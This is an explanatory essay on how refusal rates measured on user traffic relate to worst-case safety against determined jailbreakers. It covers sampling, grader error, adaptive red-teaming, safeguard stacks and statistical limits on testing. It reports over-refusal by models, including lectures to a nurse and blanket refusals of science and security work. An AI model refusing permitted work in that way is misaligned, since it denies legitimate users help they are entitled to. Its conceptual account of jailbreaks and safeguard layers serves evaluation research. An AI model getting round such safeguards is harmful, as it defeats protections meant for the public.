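# What refusal rates on natural user traffic reveal about worst-case safety

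## Two questions about a model that refuses harmful requests

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a weapon or emptying someone else's bank account. They also publish figures on how reliably the models do this, including the refusal rate, which is the share of a specified set of requests that a model declines. Testers write some of these sets, while others come from natural traffic, meaning requests that real users sent for their own purposes.

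Suppose a developer reviews a million user requests to its model, finds 2,000 that ask for something harmful, and counts 1,994 that the model declined, a refusal rate of 99.7%. We can ask how often ordinary use of this model ends in harm, and whether someone determined to get harmful help from it can succeed. The refusal rate answers much of the first question, but it is far less clear what it shows about the second. If most of the people behind those 2,000 requests asked once, in their own words, and gave up when the model declined, their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who kept trying.

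How well does a model's refusal rate in ordinary conversations predict whether it will keep refusing a determined person who tries repeatedly to get around its refusals? Where the rate predicts little, what evidence could replace it?

### Refusing, and answering safely

Refusal training teaches a model to fully answer requests that the developer's policy allows and decline the rest. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call this brittle because the decision depends on how malicious a request looks rather than on what the answer would contain. In their example, OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, received two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. It supplied the figures for one and flatly declined the other, which sounded slightly more sinister.

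As an alternative, they propose safe-completion training, which judges the answer and which OpenAI used for GPT-5. During training, each answer to a safety-related request receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A plainly unsafe answer has *s* = 0, so its reward is zero however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is low. The model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the policy permits. For a dual-use request, one that has both legitimate and harmful uses, that may mean a general explanation without the working details, or a refusal that points the user to something else useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, describes a growing line of training research moving in the same direction.

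The change complicates the counting, because a general explanation is not a refusal and so lowers the refusal rate even when it harms nobody. A reply can also count as a refusal and still be graded unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a reply in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. A count of refusals might well include that reply, but Anthropic, whose grading on this test is deliberately strict, gives it as an example of the replies that lowered the model's safety score.

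For this reason developers often report a safe completion rate instead, which is the share of responses that break no safety rule, whether the model declined or gave a harmless answer. Anthropic publishes a very similar figure called the "harmless response rate". For both figures, a grader, either a person or another model, has to label each response as safe or unsafe. Two reasonable graders could disagree about the injection reply and so report different percentages for the same model on the same requests.

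A model can also reach a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests by declining everything, including harmless requests. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, as when a nurse asks about overdose thresholds and gets a lecture. A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so the two should be reported together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra does this in one sentence, reporting a joint improvement over the previous model.

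### People who try to get around the refusal

A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to give help it is trained to withhold. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with the developer's consent, to find such failures before someone hostile does. The attackers may be staff, outside contractors or other language models.

Some attacks in these tests adapt to what the system does, while static attacks use a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a static test, for which attacker models wrote prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that those earlier models score worse on it because they were the targets. The new model's score should therefore be read with caution, since prompts aimed at an old model may miss the weak points of its successor.

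An adaptive attacker sees how the system responds and changes the next attempt accordingly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that someone who reads the replies can learn where a defence holds and where it fails, and that a prompt that is never revised cannot use this information. OpenAI runs a test with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns of conversation, and reports it separately from the fixed list of prompts.

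How far an adaptive attacker gets depends on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, time, money or skill available. Budgets are hard to compare because they come in different units. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker is allowed 400 calls to the model. For the same release, an outside firm spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. A claim that a model withstood attack is incomplete without the attack budget.

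It is also incomplete without a statement of what was attacked. Commercial services rarely give users the trained model alone. They usually add classifiers (programs that label a request or a reply as allowed or forbidden and can block it), monitor past conversations, and control who may hold an account. The model and these layers together make up the safeguard stack. The layers can differ between products that use the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

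Some published figures measure the model alone, and others include the safeguards around it. OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra cover the main model without its production safeguards. Anthropic also tests general harmful requests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, but it leaves the classifiers on when it tests resistance to cybersecurity attacks. A product may therefore do well in testing mainly because of its safeguards, even if the model alone does poorly.

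### The two quantities

Notation makes it easier to distinguish ordinary use from attack. Let *x* be an input, meaning everything the system receives before it responds, including any earlier conversation. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the response to *x* is harmful. *f*(*x*) is a probability because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

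Ordinary use has a distribution of inputs. Some turn up constantly and others almost never. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile, written here as *D*, with *D*(*x*) the probability that a randomly chosen input is *x*. Ordinary-use risk is the average of *f* over that profile:

$$R_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\, f(x)$$

Ordinary-use risk is an average that weights each input by how often users send it. It is also called the operational failure rate, the probability that the system fails on one input drawn at random from its operational profile. Suppose the invented model gave harmful answers to all six harmful requests it did not decline, and to no other request in the million. Its estimated ordinary-use risk is then six in a million.

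Worst-case risk needs a budget. Let *X_B* be the set of inputs that an attacker can find by spending at most *B*. Then

$$R_{\text{worst}}(B) = \max_{x \in X_B} f(x)$$

Worst-case risk does not depend on the operational profile. Suppose an input makes up one in a billion requests and gets a harmful response 90% of the time. It adds less than one in a billion to the average rate of harmful responses, and a sample of a million conversations would almost certainly miss it. But if an attacker can find it within budget, the worst-case risk is at least 0.9.

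In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the same two quantities for machine-learning models in general and apply them to image classifiers. They point out that a model with low average risk may still perform arbitrarily badly on any single input. They also note that a random sample is enough to estimate the average, whereas computing the maximum directly would mean searching the whole space of inputs. Their maximum covers only inputs that have some chance of occurring under *D*, but an attacker on a language model can also send text that no ordinary user would ever type.

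*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest published counterpart for language models. For each prompt that an attacker has tried, they compute the probability that the model's continuation turns harmful, and they take the largest value within a budget of *q* queries. The computation covers only the likelier continuations up to a fixed length, since the full set is too large to enumerate. The result also depends on the attacker, because a cleverer one might have found a worse prompt with the same *q* queries. Uesato and colleagues make the general point that any one attack gives only a lower bound, so the worst-case risk may be higher than the measured value.

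The formula for worst-case risk doesn't account for an attacker sending the same input repeatedly. If *f*(*x*) is 0.01 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% when *n* is 100. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers accounts for repeated attempts by setting a budget of *n* attacks and passing the model only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Neither formula weighs how bad a harmful response is. A rude joke and a working weapon design both count as one failure unless someone replaces the probability *f* with a measure of severity, as Uesato and colleagues do in their more general version.

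### Four percentages that look alike

Safety documents contain at least four percentages that people loosely describe as "how often the model refuses" or "how safe it is". All of them apply to the invented model. Suppose it also declined 4,990 of the 998,000 harmless requests in the sample, and that its developer keeps a separate set of 500 conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly.

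| Percentage | Out of what | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals over all traffic | Every request in the sample | 6,984 of 1,000,000 (0.7%) |
| Refusals over harmful requests in traffic | The requests that asked for something harmful | 1,994 of 2,000 (99.7%) |
| Over-refusals | The harmless requests | 4,990 of 998,000 (0.5%) |
| Safe completions on a hard set | Conversations chosen for their difficulty | 430 of 500 (86%) |

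The 0.7% refusal rate depends heavily on who is using the service. If twice as many people asked for harmful things next month, the rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. The rate also combines correct refusals with over-refusals. The model refuses only 0.5% of harmless requests, but these requests are so common that they account for 71% of all refusals.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier pair of models, includes a real figure based on all traffic. Fable 5's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. The figure counts sessions, and a trigger does not necessarily end in a refusal, because a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Customers can use the figure to estimate how often the safeguards will interfere with their use, but nobody could work out from it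 what share of harmful requests the safeguards catch.

The hard set is the easiest to misread, because its conversations may well come from real users. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" are of this type. OpenAI built them from challenging examples in production data, around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns in the system card that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Taking the invented model's 14% failure rate on the hard set as its everyday rate of harm would overstate that rate by a factor of more than twenty thousand. It would also be a mistake to read the 86% as worst-case safety, because the 500 conversations were hard for earlier models, and nobody was searching for the inputs that this model handles worst.

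The remaining figure, 99.7%, is the closest to what most people mean by a refusal rate on natural traffic. It means the model refused 1,994 of the 2,000 harmful requests that a person or classifier found among a million. Its weakness is that any harmful request the search missed is counted in neither the 1,994 nor the 2,000.

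## How user conversations become a refusal percentage

To produce a refusal rate, a developer first decides which conversations its staff may examine, then selects some of them by searching for harmful requests. A model answers those requests, a grader labels the answers, and the developer divides the number of refusals by a total. A different choice at any stage can change the percentage even if the model stays the same.

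### Which conversations the developer can use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company samples ordinary traffic. It covers a family of models released in July, the most capable being GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An automatic grader then checked the new replies against OpenAI's content policies.

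OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations that mix text with other media, such as images. It then sampled from the rest, with each conversation equally likely to be chosen.

The sample therefore describes text chats by people who agreed to share them. It excludes businesses that use the model through OpenAI's API and anyone who turned off data sharing. People who plan to ask for something forbidden have a reason to turn it off. Suppose 30% of conversations come from people who opted out, and 0.6% of those conversations contain a harmful request, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The harmful share would be 0.2% in the sample but 0.32% across all conversations.

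Outside researchers normally cannot see these logs, so they work with public collections. One of the best known is WildChat, which Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* It holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations. In return, users explicitly agreed that the project could collect and release their chats with identifying details removed. Sheahan and Carroll expected sensitive uses to be underrepresented because people probably hold back some messages when they know strangers may read them.

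They drew a random subset of roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Greetings are part of ordinary use, but they give a model nothing to refuse. Each one adds to the total the developer divides by, which makes violations look slightly rarer.

Other researchers have built benchmarks from small sets of difficult WildChat prompts, including one for WildGuard, a set of moderation tools. Like the hard set in the previous section, these benchmarks give little idea of how often such prompts turn up in ordinary use.

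### Sampling everything, or only what looks harmful

A uniform sample shows how often something goes wrong in everyday use. OpenAI estimated from its sample that the grader would flag about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol for breaking OpenAI's harassment policy. The estimate for forbidden sexual content was 0.07%, up from 0.05% with GPT-5.5. These rates are shares of all sampled turns, including requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

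However, a uniform sample contains few requests worth refusing. If 0.2% of requests are harmful, as with the invented model in the previous section, 100,000 conversations contain about 200 of them, spread across subjects from fraud to self-harm. Developers who want to know how their model handles harmful requests therefore usually search for them first, with a classifier or a list of suspicious terms, and compute the refusal rate on the conversations the search returns.

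Errors in the search cause errors in the refusal rate. Suppose the search finds 2,000 harmful requests, of which the model refused 1,994, but misses another 500 because their wording sounded innocent. The model may well have misjudged many of those for the same reason. If it refused only 200 of the 500, the true refusal rate is 88% (2,194 out of 2,500), but the developer would still report 99.7%.

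False alarms in the search instead lower the reported refusal rate. If a million requests include 2,000 harmful ones, a classifier that finds 90% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will return 1,800 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. A model that declines 99.7% of those harmful requests and correctly answers nearly all the harmless ones will have a refusal rate of about 64% over the flagged requests. In practice, harmless requests that trip a classifier tend to look suspicious, so the model would probably decline more of them, and these mistaken refusals would raise the reported rate.

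Developers also mix sources. To test how GPT-6 Astra handles dangerous biology requests, OpenAI combined production data with synthetic and red-teaming prompts. For cybersecurity, OpenAI scored each source separately, and which model scored higher depended on the source. On production chats, Astra's average safety score was 0.970, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. In simulated working environments that OpenAI built from real cybersecurity traces, Astra scored 0.997 and Sol 0.985.

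### Sets built from earlier failures

In the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI explained that it built its Production Benchmarks, the hard set described in the previous section, because its recent models performed close to perfectly on the older "Standard" set of forbidden requests, which could therefore no longer show small changes in safety. OpenAI described the new set as "representative of production data" in that card, and more carefully as "representative of challenging examples from production data" in later ones.

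The July scores below give the share of responses that broke no policy, for the model without the safeguards around it.

| Production Benchmarks category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 94.4% | 94.8% |
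| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% |

The sexual content row can be compared with the uniform sample because both figures describe the model without its surrounding safeguards. Sol failed on 5.2% of the benchmark conversations and 0.07% of sampled turns, a more than seventyfold difference. The gap exists partly because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with sex, and partly because OpenAI chose the benchmark conversations for their difficulty.

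The two methods show changes in opposite directions. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark, but its rate of violations in the uniform sample was 40% higher. Neither result is strong, because the benchmark difference is tiny and OpenAI counted a change in the sample as significant at a threshold that up to one in ten comparisons would pass by chance, without adjusting for the number of categories it compared.

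The benchmark categories also seem to be small. Every extremism score in the July card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, matches a multiple of 1/53 after rounding, which suggests that the category has 53 conversations. The July gore scores all match multiples of 1/65. If the gore category has 65 conversations, Sol's nine-point drop there is a difference of six conversations.

Scores on a set made of past failures can also rise by chance, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If a model has a purely random 5% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts, one pass produces about 500 failures. If the developer then runs the same model again on those 500 prompts, it fails on about 25 and scores 95%, up from zero the first time. Real failures recur more often than that, because some prompts are consistently hard. But some of a model's improvement over the predecessors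 whose mistakes filled the set may come from chance rather than better training.

The benchmark is still useful because it can reveal weaknesses that a uniform sample of practical size would mostly miss. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed on par with or better than Sol across its safety evaluations, and because this set is so hard, that result helps in comparing the two models.

### Prompts that the developer chose

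Anthropic's harmless response rate comes from tests that draw on what the company calls prompt banks, which cover 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. Even if some of the prompts began as user messages, Anthropic decided how many of each kind to include, so the rate doesn't measure how often responses are harmless in actual user traffic.

Anthropic also changes its prompts. For the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it revised its violence prompts to focus more on practical help with mass violence and less on rhetoric that justifies it. It warned that scores for earlier models might differ from those it had published. So a model's percentage can change between two system cards because the prompts changed.

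The benign prompts, which measure over-refusal, span the same policy areas and languages. They concern sensitive subjects on which an answer is appropriate, so they are harder than the average harmless request. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays the user, rather than a real person. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of the user's character, aims and tactics for that model to follow. Anthropic updates some of these scenarios to keep up with new threats.

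### Which system gives the answer

The same prompts produce different refusal percentages depending on how the model is deployed. Anthropic reports results both for the model alone and for the model on claude.ai, its consumer site, where a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation) adds safety guidance.

| Model | Harmless responses, model alone | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, model alone | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
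|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Opus 5's rate of harmful responses falls from 3.66% without the claude.ai system prompt to 1.46% on claude.ai, while its over-refusals rise fivefold. The safest of the three models also changes, from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 5 always reasons first on claude.ai, while its figures without the prompt combine runs with and without extended reasoning.

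OpenAI had to make a similar decision for the model versions it released in August. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in the product, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. This is the right choice for estimating everyday harm, but an attacker can pick whichever setting is weakest.

Two figures from the same company's traffic may describe different systems. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are based on what the model itself wrote. Sheahan and Carroll, who work with OpenAI's production data, measured the deployed system with its safeguards in place when they compared WildChat with ordinary ChatGPT use. A reply that a safeguard would have stopped counts as a violation in the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates but may not count in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison.

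### When the grader makes mistakes

When there are 100,000 conversations to grade, the grader is nearly always another model, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. If a behaviour is rare enough, even a grader that seldom makes mistakes can wrongly flag so many conversations that those errors make up almost all of the reported percentage.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 0.01% of its replies. The grader catches 90% of real violations, a share known as its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies. In a million replies there are 100 violations, and the grader finds 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable replies. That makes roughly 1,090 flagged replies, more than nine in ten of which are acceptable. The developer counts them all as violations and reports a rate of 0.11%, about eleven times the true rate.

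If the developer knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the figure. Let *p* be the true violation rate, *m* the measured rate, *c* the grader's sensitivity and *a* its false-alarm rate. The measured rate combines the violations caught with the false alarms:

$$m = c\,p + a\,(1 - p)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{m - a}{c - a}$$

With the numbers above, that is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which recovers the true rate of 0.01%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

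When violations are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the developer estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected figure would be 0.021%, twice the true rate. An estimate of 0.11% would put the corrected figure slightly below zero. To measure the false-alarm rate to within about 10% of its value, people would have to check about 100,000 acceptable replies and would expect to find around 100 false alarms, give or take ten.

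Having people reread only the replies that the grader flagged takes less work. In the example, they would read 1,090 replies, confirm 90 violations and divide by the sensitivity of 0.9 to reach 100. This removes the false alarms, but the developer still needs a good estimate of the sensitivity, which is hard to get because the ten violations that the grader missed are among almost a million replies that nobody has reread.

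A published rate limits how high the grader's false-alarm rate can be. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, OpenAI's grader would have flagged about 100 turns in every 100,000 as harassing even if none were. OpenAI reported 8.6, so its grader must have a much lower false-alarm rate on harassment than the one in the example. A large share of the 8.6 could still be false alarms.

Comparing two models with the same grader helps only partly. OpenAI compares one simulated deployment with another for a similar reason, so that faults in its method affect both sides. False alarms that are equally common for both models cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, but they still bring the ratio between the rates closer to 1. In the example, a model that broke the rules twice as often would have a measured rate of 0.118%, compared with 0.109% for the other model, which would look like an increase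 of only 8%.

On a hard set, the same grader's errors change the measured failure rate only slightly. If the true rate is 14%, the measured rate is 12.7%, mostly because the grader misses some violations. The same grader can therefore give a developer a trustworthy score on its hardest conversations but a poor estimate of everyday harm.

Graders may produce different percentages but still rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge model look for anything it considered misaligned in the replies of 15 models from four companies. When they replaced the judge with an older OpenAI model, the order changed in only 5 of the 105 possible pairs of models. They acknowledge that the judges may have favoured OpenAI's models, since both judges also came from OpenAI.

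### What counts as one failure

The last step is to calculate a percentage, which depends on whether messages or whole conversations are counted. For its tests with simulated users in distress, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that broke no policy. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing in each of ten replies, 99% of its messages pass but only about 90% of its conversations do. The two companies could therefore publish those different figures after grading the same transcripts.

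When the unit being scored changes from single requests to whole conversations, other parts of the test often change too. On single requests that touched on suicide or self-harm, Opus 5 without a system prompt gave a harmless response 99.28% of the time. In longer conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in 69%. The gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to conversation length, because the second test also has a simulated user who pushes in a planned direction, and a response must be appropriate to pass, not just harmless.

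A developer also has to decide whether to count a refusal when another model answers instead, as Claude Opus 4.8 does for Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps. Software that calls Fable 5 directly doesn't get a replacement answer by default. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI handled this by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

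### Why more blocking can mean more mistakes

Anthropic said in its June announcement that safeguards trigger in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Harmful requests are rare, and a safeguard that triggers much more often than people make them must be stopping mostly harmless work. A high trigger rate is therefore not, by itself, a sign of strong protection.

Suppose safeguards trigger in 40,000 of a million sessions, or 4%, and 2,000 of the million involve a harmful request. However the classifiers work, at most 2,000 of the triggers can be correct, so at least 38,000, or 95%, are false alarms. Making the classifiers more sensitive could double the trigger rate without catching any more harmful requests.

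Fable 5's classifiers are designed to detect topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and most people who raise those topics mean no harm, so false alarms are expected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long pieces of work, and flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. In Vals AI's tests, it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. But in Anthropic's own test of benign prompts, Fable 5 on claude.ai refused only 0.49%, with its classifiers and the switch to another model active. These results are compatible because the outside tests contain far more science and security work than a general set of sensitive questions, and because a switch that ends in a helpful answer may not count as a refusal.

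In a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had made some hidden safeguards visible, that this made them easier to get around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but that they can also get in the way of legitimate users, who may retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. "Potentially harmful" activity includes both attacks and legitimate security work that resembles them.

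A test with known answers can separate the two. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave Astra and its safeguards biology requests it had already labelled harmful or benign. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. If users sent 10,000 biology requests and 100 were harmful, then at those rates Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than Sol and about 366 more benign ones. The overall refusal rate would more than triple, and nearly all of the increase would come from benign requests.

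## What testing on ordinary use can prove

Even if a developer samples conversations at random from everything users send and grades them without error, the resulting refusal rate can show no more about its model than the same kind of test can show about a program. Software engineers worked out that limit decades ago.

### Building a profile and testing from it

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, wanted developers to test software the way customers used it. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to work out a system's operational profile and divide development effort according to it. Musa defines the profile as a list of the system's main tasks, which he calls operations, with the probability of each.

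Engineers begin by identifying who or what can start an operation. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), one of Musa's teaching slides, lists types of user, outside systems and the system itself. The engineers then estimate how often each operation occurs. Musa says in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, that this is usually not difficult because records often exist from an earlier release. For a new product, somebody has normally had to estimate its use to get it approved.

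Musa's example is Fone Follower, a disguised AT&T service that forwards calls to wherever the subscriber is. Fax calls make up 17% of its use, so they get 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each operation, testers choose among the variations with equal probability. They then run the cases in random order, at frequencies based mainly on the profile, and count failures per unit of work, such as a million calls.

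Because the test inputs arrive in roughly the proportions of real use, the failure rate in the test estimates the rate customers will experience. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, say that no other kind of testing supports such estimates directly. Musa lets testers run critical operations more often than customers would, which helps them find serious failures, but they then have to correct for the extra tests before using the failure count to estimate the rate in everyday use.

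A chatbot developer can skip much of this work by sampling its own logs. Here is a small invented profile, with the results of 10,000 tests drawn from it.

| Kind of request | Share of use | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 45% | 4,500 | 0 |
| Questions of fact | 30% | 3,000 | 1 |
| Programming | 20% | 2,000 | 1 |
| Health | 4.9% | 490 | 3 |
| Weapons and hacking | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

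The estimated failure rate is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. It is very weak evidence about requests involving weapons and hacking, because only ten tests covered them. A model that fails on one in ten such requests would still pass all ten tests 35% of the time.

### When no test fails

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn conversation contains a failure. If the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest *p* that remains satisfies

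$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper limit. The table applies it to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| Clean conversations in the test | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
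| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 10 |

A developer who finds no failures in 100,000 test conversations still can't tell whether the true number of failures is 3,000 a day or zero.

A random sample of 100,000 conversations sets a much weaker limit on the failure rate for harmful requests, because it may include only about 200 of them. Even if the model handles all 200 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for such requests is 3/200, or 1.5%.

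Safety engineers use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The strictest level, which starts at one failure in 100,000 demands, requires 300,000 demands without failure for 95% confidence and 460,000 for 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more tests, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

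### When some tests fail

A similar calculation works when the test does find failures. If failures are rare, their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *np*. After *x* failures, the 95% upper limit is the λ at which *x* or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} = 0.05$$

The upper limit on the expected number of failures is 3.0 if testing finds none, 4.7 if it finds one and 10.5 if it finds five. A single failure in 100,000 conversations therefore raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 to 4.7 per 100,000.

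For an interval that also has a lower end, statisticians usually allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For the invented model's six harmful answers in a million requests, the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1 per million. For the model's 99.7% refusal rate, the interval runs from about 99.3% to 99.9%. A model at the bottom of that interval fails to refuse about six times as often as one at the top.

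### An even chance of another clean run

These limits don't directly give the probability that the next stretch of use will be free of failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that probability with Bayesian statistics. The method starts with a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the test results.

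The prior is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and its average failure rate is *a*/*b*. After *x* failures in a test of length *t*₀, the parameters become *a* + *x* and *b* + *t*₀, so the average becomes (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*₀). The prior therefore has much the same effect as an earlier test of length *b* with *a* failures.

For an observer who knows almost nothing beforehand, they give every failure rate λ the same weight. After a clean test of length *t*₀, the updated density is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). A system with rate λ survives a further period *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*), and averaging over the possible rates gives

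$$P(\text{no failure in } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so after 100,000 clean conversations this observer sees only an even chance that the next 100,000 will also be clean. At 100 million conversations a day, the same test gives about a one in a thousand chance of a clean day. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need 1.9 billion clean test conversations.

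The even chance is consistent with the 3/*n* limit, since the same updated distribution puts 95% of its probability below 3/*t*₀. Another clean run of equal length has a 5% chance if the true rate is at that limit, and a 74% chance if the rate is a tenth of it. The even chance is the average over all the rates the observer still considers possible.

Developers usually know something about their systems before testing, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that their observer, who starts out knowing nothing, is rather unrealistic. They therefore ask what someone would have to believe before a failure-free test of 1,000 hours to conclude afterwards that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

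A developer's track record doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's first five models all met a safety target, the probability that the sixth will meet it is 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

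### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that barely met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

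Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested fast. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. A language model has some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and 30 million test conversations are feasible. But checking the answers is harder, and Butler and Finelli point out that it often takes longer than producing them. A popular chatbot also has so many conversations that a failure rate of one in ten million can still mean ten failures a day.

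Multiplying the failure rates of a model and a separate classifier can replace a long test of the two together only if their failures are independent. If the model wrongly answers one harmful request in 1,000 and the classifier misses one harmful answer in 1,000, independent failures would mean that both fail on one harmful request in a million. But suppose 1% of harmful requests are disguised, and the model and the classifier each fail on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each still fails once in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on disguised requests are independent, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of harmful requests, which is one in 10,000, a hundred times the multiplied figure.

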